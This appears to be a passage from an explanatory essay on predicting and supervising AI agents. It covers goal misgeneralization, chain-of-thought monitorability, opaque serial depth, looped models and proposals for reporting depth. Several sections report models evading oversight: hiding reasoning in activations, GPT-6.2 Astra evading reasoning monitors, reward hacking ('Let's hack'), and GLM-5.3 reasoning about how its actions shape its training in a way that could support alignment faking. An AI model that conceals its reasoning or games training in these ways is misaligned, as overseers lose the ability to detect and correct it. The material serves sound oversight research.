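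Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved how little past behavior may reveal about such an agent. They assume it has learned the true effects of its actions in training and chooses whatever its world model rates best. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients then start taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models can agree on everything the AI has observed and still disagree about these patients. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of them and the second for 80%, while in the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who has seen only the AI's past behavior can't tell which treatment it will choose for them.

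Their theorem also applies to the robot. Suppose the corridor had been closed on a share $q$ of training days, and the robot had tried both detours. When the corridor was closed, the hall got the parcel there on time 90% of the time and the laboratory only 10%. On the other days, nobody saw how the detours would have done with the corridor closed. In the worst case for the prediction, the robot's world model implies that the hall would have failed on all of those days and the laboratory would have succeeded. The observer can be certain that the robot will avoid the laboratory only if

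$$0.9q > 0.1q + (1 - q)$$

so the corridor must have been closed on more than about 56% of training days. This is a very cautious bound, because it allows for every world model that fits the observations, however odd. Someone who could read the world model from the robot's activations wouldn't need it.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's objective is known. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stresses that two different goals may produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior only afterwards. For example, if the office was always at the east end of the building during training, the robot may have learned to go east rather than to go to the office.

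If the robot relies on recognition, it doesn't compare routes, and $d$ doesn't affect its choice. Its behavior at the barrier depends on which training situations its network treats as similar. If it often encountered closed doors with a way around on the left, it may turn left even though the hall is on the right. If it never encountered anything like a barrier, it may keep pushing against it. To predict this, the observer needs to know the training cases and the features the network uses to group them. The robot's confidence would be a poor guide, as it is with human experts.

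Langosco and colleagues illustrated a similar difference by comparing the paths of two agents in a small grid world. One agent competently went to the goal's old location, while the other had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Their method estimated the probability that each path came from a goal-directed agent at more than 99.9% for the first and about 7% for the second. Such a test can show whether a goal helps predict an agent, but not whether the agent searches.

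Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal more dangerous than one that merely fails, because it can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes. The robot that pushes against the barrier does less harm than one that walks through a laboratory, which fits this view. But the ranking depends on the task, since a self-driving car with the right goal can still kill someone by freezing on a railway crossing.

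A robot that mixes the two could use learned intuition to suggest routes and search to compare them. If intuition never suggests the hall, the search can't choose it. A learned preference could also override the search, as happens in Leela's last layers. To predict the robot, the observer would then need to know the objective, the world model, the training cases and which part makes the final choice. A mixture can also correct itself. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose a target and then estimate whether it is worth pursuing, and argues that the second step can reject targets that come from misgeneralization.

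Bush and colleagues added and removed walls while the Sokoban agent was playing. An observer who assumed that the agent always searched fully would have correctly predicted that it would detour around new walls, but not that it would sometimes fail to take a new shortcut.

### Jenner's doubt about chess

Predicting a searching agent would be much easier if its objective were stored separately from the rest of the network, where researchers could read or even replace it. In the blog post about Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela, Jenner doubts that Leela has a separately stored objective. Any search it performs is probably specific to chess and reliant on many rules of thumb, and it could work without representing the goal of winning. Such a network would not count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. This is one reason Jenner considers the results only mildly useful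 for AI safety.

A more hopeful commenter suggested that if the same methods worked on an agent that plans in the real world, people could read the future actions its present action is meant to prepare for. They might then discover that it was planning to seize power, even without finding a separate objective. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less than the post had suggested, but expected the methods to be hard to transfer. Chess has exactly defined positions and moves, and a stronger engine can show which line justifies a move. For an agent in the real world, researchers might not have a single example where they know for certain why it acted.

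Jenner also acknowledged that the results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing another goal that usually coincides with winning. Reading the CoinRun agent's next 20 steps in an ordinary training level would likewise reveal that it was heading for where the coin was, but not that it would run past the coin if someone moved it.

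## What each case implies for supervising an agent

An overseer wants to stop a harmful action before the agent takes it, or at least to find out afterwards why the agent took it. Both are easier if the agent makes a plan and keeps it where the overseer can see it.

### What an overseer can inspect

Suppose the owners of the parcel robot don't want it to enter the laboratory. If an external program searches for its routes, an engineer can print the candidates with their scores, see that the laboratory route is the shortest, and block it before the robot moves. But the printout doesn't show whether the scores are right. KataGo's whole search tree could be inspected while it was losing to the ring attack, and the scores in that tree rated KataGo almost certain to win.

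If the robot runs on a language model that writes out its plan, a person or a second model can read that too, without special tools. But the text may leave out part of the reasoning, and some of what it includes may have little or no effect on what the robot does. In four-in-a-row, for example, the look-ahead that language models wrote out hardly influenced their moves.

A plan in the activations takes much more work to check. The overseer has to train a probe to find it, then change the activations to test whether the robot acts on that plan. Researchers did both with the Sokoban agent, but they could guess what form its plan would take. Nobody has a list of the plans a language model might form while operating a computer.

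If the robot acts on recognition, there is no plan to read. The overseer has to rely on the robot's training data and on tests in many situations, such as closing each door in turn and blocking corridors with different objects. These tests can miss the one change that matters, as tests of the CoinRun agent would have if nobody had thought to move the coin. Recognition does have one advantage for the overseer, which is that a robot that only recognizes can't work out a new way around a safeguard while acting, although it can repeat one that training rewarded.

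An agent that mixes search and recognition needs both kinds of supervision. Someone who read the preferred move from a middle layer of Leela, a chess network, would sometimes see a winning sacrifice even though the network then plays a different move.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Language models are easier to supervise than these comparisons suggest, because the design of a transformer limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument. Within a transformer, information moves from each layer to the next, and attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones, but it never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

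Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model has to write something down after at most 60 steps. More tokens let it do more calculations in parallel, but don't increase the number of steps it can do in a row before writing. This argument fits the experiments in which Qwen3 found the answer to a counting problem only as it wrote out the count.

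Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand it by default. The need for working memory follows from the transformer's design, but readability depends on training. Models learn to use words as people do by imitating human text, and later training could change that. Even if both claims hold, a model could write out the long, harmless part of its reasoning and keep a short, harmful part in its activations.

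Models also often write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. This habit has helped researchers catch models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But a model may lose the habit if it detects that someone is reading its reasoning, or if training has rewarded it for brevity.

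The argument from necessity applies better to search than to recognition. An agent that works out a long sabotage plan step by step will probably have to write some of it down, but one that has learned a harmful response to a familiar situation can produce that response in one forward pass. Korbak and colleagues note that as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning.

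Experiments suggest that reading a model's reasoning helps in supervising it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, in which a monitor tried to predict facts about a model's behavior, such as whether it had cheated or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that had the chain of thought did much better than monitors that had only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length was also easier to monitor than a similarly capable large model that reasoned briefly, but it needed more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. This difference between the models is what one would expect if larger networks can do more of their reasoning in their activations.

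### Opaque serial depth

To compare designs, overseers need to know how long a calculation each one can do silently. Counting layers is too crude, because a layer can contain very different amounts of computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead break the network into a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ is

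$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, and $P$ is a path through it from an input to an output. The longest path matters because operations on different paths can run at the same time, while those on one path have to wait for each other. The limit on size excludes a giant table of stored answers.

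The researchers then mark some points in the computation as readable, such as the tokens a model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through a readable point.

A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output shows how to count depth. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes two steps. The second multiplies again, adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two steps, and applies the function, for four steps in all. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three. The total depth is nine.

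Nobody can find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 8,754 |
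| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 11,662 |

The bound is measured in single arithmetic operations, not steps of reasoning. The largest model has 62 layers, so each layer accounts for about 190 operations. That model's bound for a text of $T$ tokens is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, so doubling the text's length adds only 20 operations.

Other designs allow much greater depth. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of activations per token, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer. Each formula shows how fast depth grows.

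| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes activations from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds activations back in place of written words | $L \, T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps and rewrites between tasks | No limit |

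A recurrent network, such as the Sokoban agent, can continue a hidden calculation through the whole text. A latent chain of thought removes the readable step. If the largest Gemma 3 model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its depth would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect shallow networks to plan poorly. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary programs solve efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these include planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions in sequence. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. The result concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't rule out short plans or good moves that a network stored during training.

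Opaque serial depth measures how much silent serial reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. It also depends on which points people agree to treat as readable, and the researchers have no precise definition of "readable".

### Looped models and the proposal to report depth

A looped transformer runs the activations through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token, which adds depth without adding visible text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which passes each token through its 22 layers twice. ByteDance's Ouro goes through 48 layers four times, so its calculations are as long as those of an ordinary model with 192 layers. Both models still produce readable tokens, which limits how long a calculation can run before the model writes something.

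In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping in its model GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the method further. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited their use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would be a modest increase, and Raschka notes that it could also come from adding ordinary layers.

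Outsiders had no way to check such statements. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies to regularly report their models' opaque serial depth and let third parties verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Verifiers could work without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies could also state depth as a multiple of some open model's depth.

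Redwood Research also wants companies to stress-test models by instructing or training them to hide their reasoning, and to publish a policy on how they will trade off performance against ease of monitoring. The stress tests are essential because we can't tell from depth alone whether people can follow what a model writes.

In a companion document, Redwood Research counts a step as readable if the model writes it in tokens whose meanings come from its early training on material that people can understand. Tokens that developers invent later don't count, nor do blends of several tokens. Text that becomes garbled during further training still counts, because Redwood wanted a measure that a company could calculate before training a model. A model could therefore have a low depth even if people can't understand its chain of thought.

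By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Their rough formula for a standard transformer allows a comparison with Leela:

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{length}\rceil + 17\right)$$

Here the width is the number of activations per token, the length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Leela has 15 layers, 768 activations per square and 64 squares, which gives $15 \times (40 + 6 + 17) = 945$. Leela makes some use of positions seven plies ahead within that depth. The deepest language models have many times that depth in each forward pass, but they need some of it to process language. Some high counts also come from long chains of trivial operations.

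### How much models can do without writing

Depth limits silent reasoning, but overseers also need to know how much models can do within that limit. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes *Think Fast*, a study they published with colleagues in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use. Prompts and output limits kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

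The yardstick was the time a person needs for the same question with a calculator, pencil and paper. The researchers measured or already had these times for some benchmarks, and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its success rate to human time $t$. Such a curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. At $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time.

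GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, earlier found a doubling time of 182 days for software agents that could write out their reasoning. At those rates, the horizon with written reasoning grows about fourfold in the time the other doubles. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

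The share of what models can do that relies on readable reasoning has grown, which is partly good news for overseers. But models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. If this trend continues, by 2030 they will be able to silently answer questions that take people about 25 minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of the three minutes is reasoning, because a person may need that long to work out an answer that a model has memorized. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tracks reasoning imperfectly. They also measured the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can skip about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. This should help with widely known facts, which o3-mini would also have memorized and could answer in few tokens. It can't detect answers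 or shortcuts that GPT-5.5 has stored and o3-mini has not. New questions that closely resemble familiar ones but have different answers would be a better test for these, for the same reason that altered chess positions are.

The difference matters because a remembered answer involves no hidden reasoning. If models can do three minutes' worth of reasoning silently, Ward and colleagues think this might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough to plan a long deception. They claim only that this much reasoning could go unseen, not that current models hide it. The limit may be higher, because models that normally reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once.

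### Replacing the objective

A more ambitious approach would avoid the need to read every plan. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that researchers "retarget the search". He thought a capable agent might contain a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as one of its inputs, because the agent has to solve many different subproblems. Researchers could then find this process, where it receives its goal, and the agent's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as its users' intentions. They would then make that concept the goal.

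This would be simple with the parcel robot if its objective contained a penalty $d$ for disturbing the laboratory. Its owners could raise $d$ from 0 to 10. The laboratory route's total would then rise from 12 to 22, and the robot would take the hall, which has a total of 16. A robot that acts on recognition has no such number to change, so its owners would have to retrain it.

AlphaZero comes close to this because its search program is separate from its neural network. If an engineer reversed the sign of every value the network returned, the program would search for ways to lose. But the learned intuition that guides the search wouldn't change. The policy network would still assign high probabilities to winning moves, so a short search would waste most of its simulations on them.

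When the search is inside a network, the proposal requires much more. The network must have a search process that works for different goals, and its goal must be separate enough to replace. Jenner doubts that Leela has either. The Sokoban agent searches for routes in a limited sense, but its pull towards the targets seems to be built into the same learned weights that produce the routes. Steering changed the agent's plan but not its objective, and once the steering stopped, the agent usually went back to solving the level.

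The search also has to determine what the agent does, which look-ahead in Leela doesn't always do. Finally, the concept that researchers insert has to remain accurate in the unusual situations a search may find. Otherwise a search aimed at "what the users want" could settle on a plan that scores too highly because the agent's concept of what they want is inaccurate, much as KataGo's search relied on its network's misjudgment of the rings. Nobody has yet shown that an advanced language model meets all these conditions.

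### What overseers can read in current models

Until something like this works, much of the supervision of language models depends on reading what they write. Two researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, describe an example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026). While reviewing transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might affect its later training. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training.

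This look-ahead extends beyond the task. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Based on many transcripts, Højmark and Newman guess that the model developed this habit by trying to work out what would earn reward during reinforcement learning. They urge developers to look for it throughout training and publish what they find.

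The researchers could find this reasoning without looking for it because the model had written it out. If it had stayed in the activations, someone would have had to suspect it and build a probe to detect it. The transcripts can't show how often GLM-5.3 has such thoughts without writing them, and establishing how much the written ones change its behavior would take further experiments.

Reading a model's chain of thought may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

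The cause of the decline in GPT-6 Astra is unclear. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being an important part of the cause, whereas Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This is what we would expect from the argument about serial reasoning. OpenAI also said that it will need to strengthen its monitoring, possibly by adding monitoring of the model's activations.
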